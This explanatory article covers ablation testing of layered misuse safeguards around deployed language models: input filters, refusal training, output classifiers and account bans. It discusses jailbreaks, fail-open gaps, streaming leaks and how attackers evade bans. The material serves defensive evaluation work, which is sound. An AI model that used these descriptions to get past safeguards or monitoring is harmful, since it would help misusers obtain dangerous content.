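# Switching off individual misuse safeguards to test defence in depth

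## The safeguards around a deployed model, and why testers remove them one at a time

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to stop people from using them for serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both use several safeguards, so that a request that gets past one may still be blocked by another. Ablation tests measure what each safeguard contributes. In machine-learning research, ablation means removing one component of a system to see what the rest does without it. In these tests, testers switch off or weaken one safeguard, send the system a set of harmful requests, and count how many get a harmful answer.

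A safeguard layer is any component that can stop a harmful request or answer, and the layers together form the stack. There are four kinds of layer. Input filters inspect the request before the model answers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Output classifiers inspect the answer before or while the user receives it. Account-level controls act on the user rather than a single message, through identity checks, tiered access, rate limits, review of past use and bans.

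### One harmful request on its way through

Suppose a user asks for help with making a virus spread more easily. Before any software examines the request, the developer already has some information about the sender, such as whether they have verified their identity, which access tier their account belongs to, and what they have asked for in the past. An account-level control can use this information to turn the user away or to set how strictly the later layers treat the request. OpenAI uses it to adjust strictness in GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), accounts it assesses as higher risk get a more conservative version of the model's refusal behaviour, while security professionals it has vetted can get a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code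 showing that an attacker could use a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it.

Next, the input filter checks the wording of the request. Some input filters are plain rules, such as a list of forbidden terms; others are classifiers, models that sort text into categories. The filter can block the request or pass it to a slower, more careful check. It runs before there is an answer to check, so it has trouble with questions that a vaccine researcher and an attacker would phrase alike.

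If the request gets through, the model processes it together with the rest of the conversation. Refusal training gives the model an option that no filter has. Besides declining outright, it can answer at a level of generality that gives an attacker nothing to act on; in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), both kinds of response count as safe. The weak point is the jailbreak, a prompt that someone has written to get around the training. (For testing, developers also keep helpful-only models, variants that comply with nearly all requests.)

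The output classifier checks the model's answer, which usually shows more clearly than the question whether the exchange is harmful. It can withhold the answer or cut it off midway. GPT-6 Astra has two safeguards of this kind. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers monitor numerical patterns inside the model while it writes. When a pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user until a separate check has confirmed or dismissed the suspicion. For all conversations, a fast classifier picks out messages that touch on biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. That model sorts answers into threat categories and blocks the high-risk ones. Because the system monitors prompts as well as answers, it acts as both an input filter and an output classifier.

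The last safeguard is account review, which happens too late to block an answer the model has already given. Reviewers and automated systems can look at many conversations together, notice a user who keeps trying, and restrict, suspend or ban the account. OpenAI considers a single leaked answer less worrying than it sounds because it hypothesizes that an attacker in biology would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Anthropic, in its Risk Report of February 2026, similarly assumes that a non-expert would probably need dozens of queries over weeks if not months. Even so, Anthropic has given less priority to offline monitoring, a delayed search of past traffic for jailbreaks in use, because it did not find this actionable enough. Its safeguards for its more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, rely largely on classifier guards that check inputs and outputs in real time.

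### Defence in depth and the multiplication argument

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It uses several protections against the same failure, so that the system stays safe when some of them fail. Nuclear power plants rely on it, and OpenAI uses the phrase for its own approach, most recently as a heading in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain the idea with the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only where the holes in all the slices line up. The paper is about methods for aligning AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to filters against misuse.

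How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether it misses the same harmful requests as the first. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and has two layers that each miss 10% of them. The first lets 100 through. If the second layer's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 90 of those 100, and only 10 requests, or 1% of the total, get past both. If the second layer misses exactly the same requests as the first, all 100 reach the user and the second layer adds nothing. Dung and Mai make the same argument with ten protections that each fail one time in ten. Their combined failure rate is one in ten billion if the failures are unrelated, and one in ten if they always coincide.

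Testers have to measure where a real stack lies between these extremes. Developers try to make the safeguards' misses unrelated. OpenAI, for example, trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Separate training may help, but it doesn't establish that the misses are unrelated.

The multiplication also applies only to protections that back each other up, and not all do. In ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, a classifier picked out biology-related content and passed it to a reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see it. A harmful answer that the classifier failed to recognise as biology never reached the reasoning model. OpenAI reported that the classifier recognised 96% of biology-related content and that the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set. Such a pair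 counts as one layer because, on any given set of requests, it can catch no more than the weaker of its two parts would catch alone.

### Breach rate and false refusal rate

Testers measure a stack's performance with two rates. The breach rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that result in a harmful answer reaching the user. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that go unanswered. Testers need both because a system that answers nothing has a breach rate of zero. If a layer that can only block changes either rate, it lowers the breach rate or raises the false refusal rate, and in practice it tends to do some of each.

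SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, measured something close to both rates on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards in place. The figures that OpenAI published imply that 17.1% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal got through, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, while the false refusal rate on benign requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. The 17.1% is best read as a ceiling on the breach rate, since SecureBio had noted in its assessment of Sol that answers which are not refusals vary a good deal in risk. OpenAI warned customers in *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement from two days before the release, that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

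### How one layer hides another

Neither rate shows which layer blocked a harmful request, because a test of the whole stack records only that something stopped it. If the output classifier catches every harmful answer, the breach rate is zero whether the model's refusal training is excellent or absent. This effect, called masking, also works in the other direction. A model that refuses every test request never produces a harmful answer, so the output classifier goes untested. Logging which layer acted only partly solves this, because a request stopped at one layer doesn't test the layers after it.

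A case from late 2026 shows masking in practice. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra to the public on 17 November, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every variant with full production safeguards refused the requests in a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening throughout the assessment. An early variant with the system-level classifiers disabled rarely refused them. Earlier pre-release models tested in the same configuration, including GPT-6 Astra, did not have this fault. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. A tester with access only to the production configuration would have recorded the same result before and after the fix.

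A weakness in one layer can do harm even if another layer normally covers it, because the other layer is missing or weakened for some customers by design. Anthropic lets vetted customers use its models without the restrictions of the classifier guards: one life sciences company can use up to 10,000 such exemptions, other exemptions apply to a few hundred users, and US government staff with security clearances can get access on the same terms. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, describes a newer arrangement of this kind. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2, mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Classifiers can also break down. Anthropic expects this to be rare, but it would be worse, in Anthropic's view, for its output classifiers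 to be down for a period while harmful queries got answers than for a universal jailbreak (a technique that works across many different requests) to be available for a period.

### Three questions that ablation can answer

To find out whether a layer does anything at all, testers compare a system that has only that layer switched on with a system that has none. To find out whether the other layers suffice without it, they switch off that layer and leave the others running. To find out whether the layers fail together, they have to record which layers missed each request and calculate how strongly the misses are correlated.

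How well a safeguard works alone, how much it adds to the others, and whether they fail together are easy to confuse, and answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose an input filter and an output classifier each catch the same 90% of harmful requests. Switching off the filter leaves the breach rate unchanged because the classifier catches the same requests, and both always fail on the remaining 10%. Switching off a filter that catches nothing would also leave the breach rate unchanged. A tester who ran only this comparison could not tell a filter that duplicates the classifier from one that does not work, although the duplicate would be valuable if the classifier failed.

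### Testing the model alone and testing the deployed system

Many of the safety scores that developers publish measure the model without the rest of the stack. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak evaluations directly on the main model and notes that they cover only one layer. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about severe biological harm, GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. Customers used Sol with production classifiers behind it, so its score doesn't show that nine in ten such prompts worked against the deployed system. A low score for Sol was also to be expected, because the prompts came from attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The 98.2% likewise measures Astra's refusal training, not the strength of its classifiers.

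In its account of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI claimed more than its results support. The model alone gave safe responses to 87.9% of a set of difficult prompts written by experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. OpenAI described the remainder as the cases in which its other safeguards "are needed and play an active role in creating safety". The score shows that those safeguards are needed, but only running the same prompts through them would show whether they stop the other 12.1%.

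Testing a deployed system as a customer would use it can find faults that belong to no single layer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 both in parts and from end to end. OpenAI disabled selected safeguards so that the institute could probe parts of the system separately. The institute found configuration faults that could have let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing a classifier separately would not have revealed these faults, because it shows only how well the classifier judges the content it receives.

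## How input filters, refusal training and output classifiers are switched off or weakened

A developer can switch off a classifier by skipping it or by letting it run and ignoring its decisions, or can weaken it gradually. The breach rate in an ablation test may differ between these methods. Testers cannot skip refusal training, because it is part of the model, so they use a different model instead.

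### Input filters: full bypass and shadow mode

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an input filter that Anthropic built. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model to generate example conversations from it, then trained a classifier on those examples. The classifier is also a language model. It receives the whole input inside a template that describes the task, and the next word it predicts is its classification of the input.

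In a full bypass, the request goes to the model without running through the input filter. This removes the filter's blocking, the delay it adds, and anything that depends on its output, such as a slower second check or a flag on the user's account. The tester also gets no record of what that output would have been.

In shadow mode, the filter runs and logs its verdict, but the system treats every request as allowed. The user gets the same answer as if the filter were bypassed, and the tester learns which harmful requests the filter would have caught.

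Developers also use shadow mode to test a classifier on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's newer classifier system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, so the system would have added false refusals on at most about 0.05% of queries. The flag rate doesn't show how many harmful requests the system missed, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained.

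Shadow mode reflects enforcement less accurately in long conversations. Enforcement would have stopped the exchange at the first flag, so the log after that point shows a conversation that would have gone differently. A blocked user might also have rephrased the request and tried again, which a user who gets an answer has no reason to do.

The log must also stay hidden from the rest of the system, because it could otherwise affect how the system behaves. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI operators in a simulated control room, gives its safety adviser four settings: disabled, advisory only, a veto that an operator can override with a documented reason, and a binding veto. The advisory setting looks like shadow mode, but the adviser still reports its opinion, which can influence what the operators do.

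### Weakening a filter by degrees

Most classifiers return a score, and the system blocks content that scores above a threshold the developer chooses, so a higher threshold lets more through. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, which the team tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the team had also extended the list of permitted content and the training data, so the thresholds explain only part of the change.

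Sharma and colleagues chose the later thresholds for the input and output classifiers together. They tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system's false refusals stayed under fixed limits. This complicates a leave-one-out test, which switches off one layer and leaves the others on. If a tester switches off the input classifier, the output classifier keeps a threshold chosen for two classifiers. A developer with only the output classifier could make it stricter, because the input classifier would no longer add false refusals that count towards the limits. The test therefore measures the effect of suddenly losing the input classifier fairly well, but overstates what a developer would lose by planning to do without it.

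Comparing filter thresholds can give misleading results if the model writes new answers for each test. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) filtered the answers of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. He tested 48 configurations, combining three filter settings with four safety instructions that he could switch on or off. On 50 requests for malware, with none of the instructions on, the breach rate was 48% without the filter, 44% when it blocked at a score of 0.5, and 38% when it blocked at 0.8. On a fixed set of answers, the 0.8 threshold couldn't block more than the 0.5 threshold, because any answer that scores 0.8 also scores above 0.5. But the answers were new for each configuration, and the two rates differ by only three requests out of 50. A tester can avoid this problem by storing one set of answers and applying every threshold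 to it. Abdulkadir also used one classifier both to filter the answers and to grade them, which he names as a bias, since the grading can miss the same harmful answers as the filter.

A tester can also replace a classifier with a smaller one. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that larger ones were consistently more robust. A weak classifier of the same design represents a cheap or outdated safeguard more realistically than no classifier does.

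A filter that leaves a topic uncovered keeps its full strength on every other topic. Sharma and colleagues trained one pair of classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons, and that training would not make them block a request about computer intrusion. In ChatGPT agent, the system can miss a topic earlier, when a classifier selects biology-related content for the reasoning model to check. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to recognise at least 95% of such content, and loosening it would weaken both the classifier and the reasoning model's check.

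### Failing open and failing closed

When a classifier crashes or takes too long to answer, the system must either let the waiting request through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). OpenAI reported reliability above 99.9% for both parts of ChatGPT agent's monitor. That still allows up to a thousand failures in a million checks, which would lead to unchecked answers if the system fails open or needless refusals if it fails closed.

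The same rule can determine the result of an ablation test. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured the size of this effect in BARBICAN, a prompt injection defence from their own research group. Prompt injection hides malicious instructions in the documents or web pages that a model reads through its tools. The attacker is usually someone other than the user, but the defence layers work much as they do against misuse. Early stages deal with the clear cases and send borderline inputs to a classifier called the arbitrator. If the arbitrator's verdict leaves a case unresolved, BARBICAN blocks it.

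The researchers ran 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, through the system, and 7,453 reached the arbitrator. They then disabled the arbitrator in several ways and counted how many of the 25,000 final decisions changed.

| What "off" means for the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Fails open: its inputs count as allowed | 674 |
| Fails closed: its inputs get no verdict, and the system blocks them unless another rule releases them | 135 |
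| Built-in fallback: the system treats its inputs as attacks | 12 |
| It runs, but its verdict is always "harmless" | 140 |
| It runs, but its verdict is always "malicious" | 12 |

When the arbitrator failed open, its inputs also escaped the rule that blocks unresolved cases. A later check stopped 6,767 of them, but the other 686 got through, compared with 12 in normal operation. Most of this increase of 674 came from bypassing the rule, though a conventional ablation would have reported all of it as the arbitrator's contribution.

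The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of the arbitrator's verdicts, because the routing and the default block stay in place. Together they show that the verdicts could affect at most 152 inputs. All 152 were attacks, so a perfect classifier could do no better there than one that always returned "malicious". When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used a much stronger classifier as the arbitrator, the results hardly changed.

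This is a reason for testers of misuse safeguards to use shadow mode rather than bypass. Shadow mode has the same effect on the user as fixing the verdict at "harmless", if the rest of the system handles the request as it would after a real "harmless" verdict. Whichever method testers use, they need to report what happened to the missing layer's inputs, and few do. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined a sample of 19 layered defences against prompt injection. The developers of 16 had measured the parts by removing or isolating them, and the developers of only one had fully stated what happened to a removed part's inputs.

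### Output classifiers and streamed answers

Testers can bypass an output classifier, run it in shadow mode or weaken it in the same ways as an input filter. The other effects depend on when the classifier checks the model's answer.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents an open classifier for checking a model's answers, describes three ways to run the check. The system can check the finished answer after showing it, but the user may already have read it. It can hold the answer back until the check is done, but then the user has to wait. Or the classifier can score the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) as it streams, and stop the model if the score crosses a threshold.

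A streaming classifier must decide at every token whether to stop the answer, whereas a classifier that checks finished text decides once and sees the whole answer. The streaming classifier also can't retract text the user has already seen. In Anthropic's 2025 design, the score at each token estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and generation stops the first time the score passes the threshold. An answer is therefore blocked if its score is too high at any point, not only at the end, so the same classifier with the same threshold will block more answers when it streams, including harmless ones.

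Developers reduce such false alarms by requiring more evidence of harm. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't end the answer. In most of the experiments in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), an answer counts as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) acts only after it has found *k* harmful tokens, a number the operator sets. Raising *k* is another way to weaken a layer gradually. It reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text reach the user before the answer stops.

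A tester who grades only complete answers will miss harmful text that users see before an output classifier stops the stream. Sharma and colleagues estimated how often this happens, using 10,000 answers that their model had given to jailbreak prompts. Their system blocked 96.70% of them. They cut each answer that the output classifier had stopped at the token where the stream would have ended, and found that the visible part was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. If every unblocked answer was also harmful, the breach rate would be about 4.5%, compared with 3.3% in a test that counts every flag as a successful defence. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flag at any point as a successful defence in their tests on stored jailbreaks, and they note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

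Harmful text can also appear outside the answer. OpenAI acknowledged that users of ChatGPT agent might briefly see disallowed biological information in a summary of the model's reasoning even when the system blocked the final answer. The company judged the risk limited, but a tester who saves only final answers would record no breach.

A streaming classifier can also learn in training to judge the prompt instead of the answer. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, nearly every answer in typical collections of harmful answers is harmful from the first token, so a classifier can score well from the prompt alone. Such a classifier would act as a second input filter and would probably miss many of the same requests as the first. To prevent this, HaloGuard's developers added 106,043 corrective examples and marked where the harm begins in every unsafe answer.

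### Classifiers with no clean boundary between them

In recent designs it can be hard to say which layer a tester has switched off. Anthropic's 2025 system had separate input and output classifiers, but further testing found harmful answers that looked innocent when read without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone and then checks the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes. They used it without a separate output classifier, although they note that the two could work together. Such a system has no separate input filter to remove. A tester could turn off the prompt-only check, but no customer has used that configuration.

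The version for production adds a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, as GPT-6 Astra's activation classifiers do. The probe checks every exchange using almost no extra compute, and it sent about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the larger classifier at 0.45. If a tester removes the probe, either nothing reaches the larger classifier, which amounts to switching off the whole safeguard, or everything does, which could make the safeguard stricter than before. The tester would also need to adjust the threshold, since it was meant for the combined score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has also added probes to Gemini in production, so the problem is not limited to Anthropic.

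### Refusal training and the helpful-only substitute

The model receives the request that passed the input filter, along with the rest of the conversation and any developer instructions. It responds with text rather than an "allow" or "block" verdict that could be logged, so someone has to judge whether the text is a refusal, a safe general answer or a harmful one. Refusal training changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so there is no separate component to bypass. For the same reason, there is no shadow mode in which the model answers fully and also records that it would have refused.

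Testers therefore use a helpful-only model. Sharma and colleagues define this as a model trained for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines it as a model that answers any request, even a harmful one. The second definition is not quite accurate, since Sharma and colleagues found that such models occasionally refuse or go off topic. A tester should count the remaining refusals before treating refusal training as switched off.

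Developers often use helpful-only models to find out what a malicious user could do with a system. OpenAI gave a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent to eight people from SecureBio and seven other specialists for that purpose. The model used in such a test can also differ from the public version in other ways. In an ablation, the missing refusals should be the only difference, because the effects of any others would be mixed with the effect of removing refusals.

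Because the two models were trained differently, the substitute may be somewhat better or worse at the task. If it writes a more accurate protocol than the public model would have, the breach rate rises for a reason unrelated to refusals.

Wording is probably the bigger problem when testing the output classifier. A jailbroken model may write vaguely, add warnings, or use an odd format required by the prompt, whereas a helpful-only model can answer a plain question plainly. The classifier's success on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on the other.

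This could bias the result in either direction. Anthropic trained its 2025 output classifier on answers written by a helpful-only model, so a test that uses similar answers may overstate how well the classifier works. But Sharma and colleagues suspect that the poor answers a model gives under some jailbreaks look more suspicious and are easier to catch. In that case, the fluent answers of a helpful-only model would be the harder test. Collecting both kinds of answer and comparing how many the classifier catches would show which way the bias runs for a given stack.

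Substituting a helpful-only model is a bigger problem when the safeguards include a probe. The probe that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 works on that model's activations. Even a closely related helpful-only variant has different activations, which the probe may classify wrongly, so the substitution disturbs a second layer as well as removing the first. A partial remedy would be to have the helpful-only model write the answers, then run the public model over the finished text and apply the probe to its activations. The activations would then come from the right model, though that model might never have written those answers.

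### Why the order of the layers matters

If every layer can only allow or block a request, and each judges the same text whatever the others decide, their order doesn't change the breach rate, because a request gets through only if all of them allow it. The order affects only how much compute is used and which layer the log records as blocking the request. Under these conditions, a tester can record each layer's verdicts once in shadow mode and calculate the breach rate for any combination of layers.

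A tester cannot use old verdicts to calculate the effect of removing a layer that changes the text. Each of the ten optional guardrails in *NRT-Bench* can modify a message as well as allow or block it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares filters with a refusal-priming prompt, an instruction meant to make the model refuse more readily. When a tester removes a layer of this kind, the model receives a different prompt and may write a different answer, so the tester has to rerun everything after the missing layer, including the output classifier.

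BARBICAN has a front layer that decodes disguised text before the four main stages examine it. Without this decoder, those stages would have to examine the disguised version, and a leave-one-out test would count their extra misses as the decoder's contribution. That count measures what the stack loses without the decoder, but not how many attacks the decoder can recognise, since its role is to make them readable for the other stages. Moving the decoder behind the filters would make it useless to them, even if every component stayed the same.

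Layers that only block can depend on each other too. Anthropic trained its 2025 input classifier to block requests for answers in a code that nobody could understand without seeing the question. The output classifier didn't receive the question, so it relied on the input classifier to prevent such answers. Switching off the input classifier means the output classifier has to judge text that it seldom received before, so its catch rate may fall even though it hasn't changed.

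### What a switched-off layer does and does not simulate

Real attackers cannot switch safeguards off, so a sceptic may doubt that we can learn anything about them from these tests. OpenAI has pointed out that conditions were unusual in its work with the UK AI Security Institute, where testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and account bans were disabled. Outside attackers have neither advantage, and OpenAI concluded that some of the failures would be much harder for them to find.

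Safeguards can also stop working without anyone deliberately switching them off. An attacker may find a way past one, a server may go down, or an engineer may make a mistake. Anthropic ran a bug bounty on its first classifiers, paying outsiders to find jailbreaks, and one participant seemed to have found a universal one. It turned out that the output classifier had worked, but an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after it flagged the answer.

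Such faults can last a long time if other layers hide them. BARBICAN's arbitrator ran with a setting meant for a different family of models, which garbled the text it received. None of the system's overall scores revealed this. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş corrected the setting, only 55 of the 25,000 decisions changed, 48 of them for the worse. Switching the arbitrator off in a test would have come close to simulating the fault it already had.

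Switching off an input filter simulates an outage almost exactly, provided that the test follows the system's real rule for failing open or closed. With the filter gone, ordinary harmful requests in plain language reach the model. It simulates a bypass less accurately, because in a real bypass the filter is still running and only prompts that can pass it reach the model. The attacker's changes to the wording also affect the model and the output classifier.

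Changing a prompt to get it past safeguards can make the model's answer less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they wrapped the questions in two known attacks, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they gave a sample of prompts from their bug bounty to a helpful-only model with no classifiers. It gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. A test that switches off a filter and sends plain requests would miss this loss of quality and so overstate the harm from a bypass.

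Developers can't count on this loss of performance, however. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 30–40% of its performance, depending on the benchmark, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 25%. Altered wording that gets a request past the input filter can also lead to an answer that the output classifier fails to recognise, in which case a test with plain requests would understate the harm.

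To simulate a bypass, testers need prompts that the filter allowed while it was on. They can collect these with the filter enforcing its decisions, then send them to the remaining layers. If the filter instead runs in shadow mode, recording its decisions without blocking anything, the full set of requests shows what an outage would let through, and the subset the filter would have allowed shows what happens after a miss. That subset represents a deliberate bypass only if someone wrote the prompts to get past that filter.

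## How account-level controls are tested

Account-level controls are harder to test than filters because they work over days or months, whereas a fixed set of requests is enough to test a filter. Identity checks and access tiers come before any use of the model, rate limits apply during use, and reviews and bans follow later. Testers who want to study the other layers often switch bans off, so their results leave out whatever protection the bans would have added.

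### Identity checks and tiered access

In 2026 developers came to rely on these checks most visibly in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may need the same exploit. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI was moving from restricting what its models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. It planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the checks on individuals include government ID, and that they must also own a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.

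OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra, at first giving full access to the model's cybersecurity capabilities only to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The second tier allows penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

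| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations, after a review in collaboration with the US government | Up to 25 |

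Approval relaxes the other layers but does not remove them. For example, Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and it warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work.

Testers can easily measure what a tier unlocks, as OpenAI did when it ran Astra on exploit tasks with and without the permissive Daybreak Blue configuration. Such a comparison does not show how often an attacker could obtain approval. Measuring that would require people to apply under false pretences, and neither company appears to have published such a test. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the safety of ChatGPT agent would depend partly on a planned access programme for biology, including the participants' own security. It judged the risk minimal because of the programme's strict conditions and vetting, but reported no measurement of either.

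### Rate limits, review and bans

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given period, so how much it hinders an attacker depends on how many requests the attacker needs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a hypothetical developer might make to show that its safeguards keep risk low. In the paper's example, experts judge that a novice attacker would gain nothing further from having more than three queries answered a day. A limit that low would make a chatbot useless to most customers. Rate limits therefore do little against someone who already has a working jailbreak, though they can slow someone who is still looking for one and often failing. Testers who work without rate limits should report how many requests each successful attack took to develop.

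Developers review conversations after they happen. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI combined automated scans with human reviewers who had expertise in biological threats. The hypothetical developer in the safety case first suspends the account temporarily, then warns the user, and bans the account if the suspicious requests continue. Reviewers need stored conversations, so Anthropic requires customers in its verification programme to allow data retention. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for certain models can keep it for internal use, which leaves reviewers less to examine.

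OpenAI has tested this process on a small scale. It ran two days of traffic from its red team, the people it had asked to attack ChatGPT agent, through its enforcement system. Every tester active in those two days ended up in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff reviewed and banned them. This shows that the process could work from start to finish on people trying hard to get harmful answers. OpenAI did not report how long the bans took, how many harmful answers the testers got before they were banned, or how many innocent users the process would have banned.

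### Testing with bans suspended

Clymer and colleagues argue that testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and get more variable results. Suspending bans therefore lets a developer learn more about its classifiers and refusal training for the same money.

When bans are disabled for a test, the results don't reflect the consequences of being caught. An attack that took a thousand flagged attempts to develop counts the same as one that worked on the first try, although a real attacker might have lost the account long before then. The UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI had this limitation because OpenAI had disabled bans for it. Late in that work, finding an attack that beat all the moderation layers triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI inferred that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker developing such an attack and that a ban would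 eventually follow. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish how many flags were triggered or how many lead to a ban.

Leaving accounts open and recording when each ban would have come can recover some of this information. If the testers don't know about the record, they have no reason to be careful, so they will probably reach the ban sooner than an attacker who wants to keep the account, which makes bans look more effective than they are. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by telling testers when they would have lost the account and adding a penalty to the time they have spent, so testers can carry on but still have a reason to avoid flags.

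To set the time penalty for each ban, a separate team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so experts estimate how well those would work. For each ban, the developer then adds the penalty to the time an attacker needs. As an invented example, suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. Five bans that each add two days would make it 60. The bans help because some attackers who would have lasted 50 days give up before day 60.

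This method treats a ban as a delay, which is reasonable for attackers who can come back under another name. It leaves out attackers who stop because they fear being reported to the police.

### How many attackers escape a ban

Calculating the effect of bans from the average rate at which classifiers flag harmful attempts can give a badly misleading result. In an invented example, a single flag leads to a ban, and an attacker needs 20 attempts. If the classifiers flag each attempt with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the account escapes a ban with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.

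Now suppose that the classifiers never flag the methods used by half the attackers, and flag each attempt by the other half with probability 0.2. The average probability of a flag is still 0.1 per attempt, but the first half always escape, and the second half escape with probability 0.8^20, or about 1%. About 51% of all attackers therefore escape.

The gap widens with more attempts. After 100 attempts, fewer than one in 10,000 attackers would escape in the first case, and half would still escape in the second. When one flag is enough for a ban, differences in flag probability between attackers always raise the share who escape above the figure calculated from the average. This is because an attacker with flag probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of escaping after *n* attempts, which is a convex function of *p* when *n* is greater than one.

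Testers should report flags separately for each attack method. Clymer and colleagues show some of the variation between attackers by plotting each tester's successes against the time spent. The mix of methods can also change after release, because people share jailbreaks. If attackers who would have been flagged all learn a method that is never flagged, the classifiers will miss every attacker, even though their performance on the old test set stays the same.

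### When bans depend on other layers

Bans often rely on the classifiers that block messages. In the hypothetical developer's system, the input and output classifiers block harmful content and log each incident, and the developer uses the log to decide whom to suspend or ban. If a tester bypasses a classifier completely, it no longer blocks content or logs incidents. The tester meant to remove one layer but has also disabled bans, at least for misuse that nothing else detects.

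Shadow mode keeps the flags if the ban system still receives them as usual. Comparing shadow mode with a full bypass shows how much of the loss comes from missing blocks and how much from missing bans. A full bypass is still the right test for an outage, because a crashed classifier would send no flags either.

Even shadow mode may change when bans happen, because attackers who get an answer stop retrying and so collect fewer flags. Replacing the public model with a helpful-only model has a similar effect. In the invented example, an attacker who needs 20 attempts to get past the public model's refusals escapes a ban 12% of the time. If the helpful-only model answers on the second attempt, the attacker escapes a ban 81% of the time, even though the ban system is unchanged.

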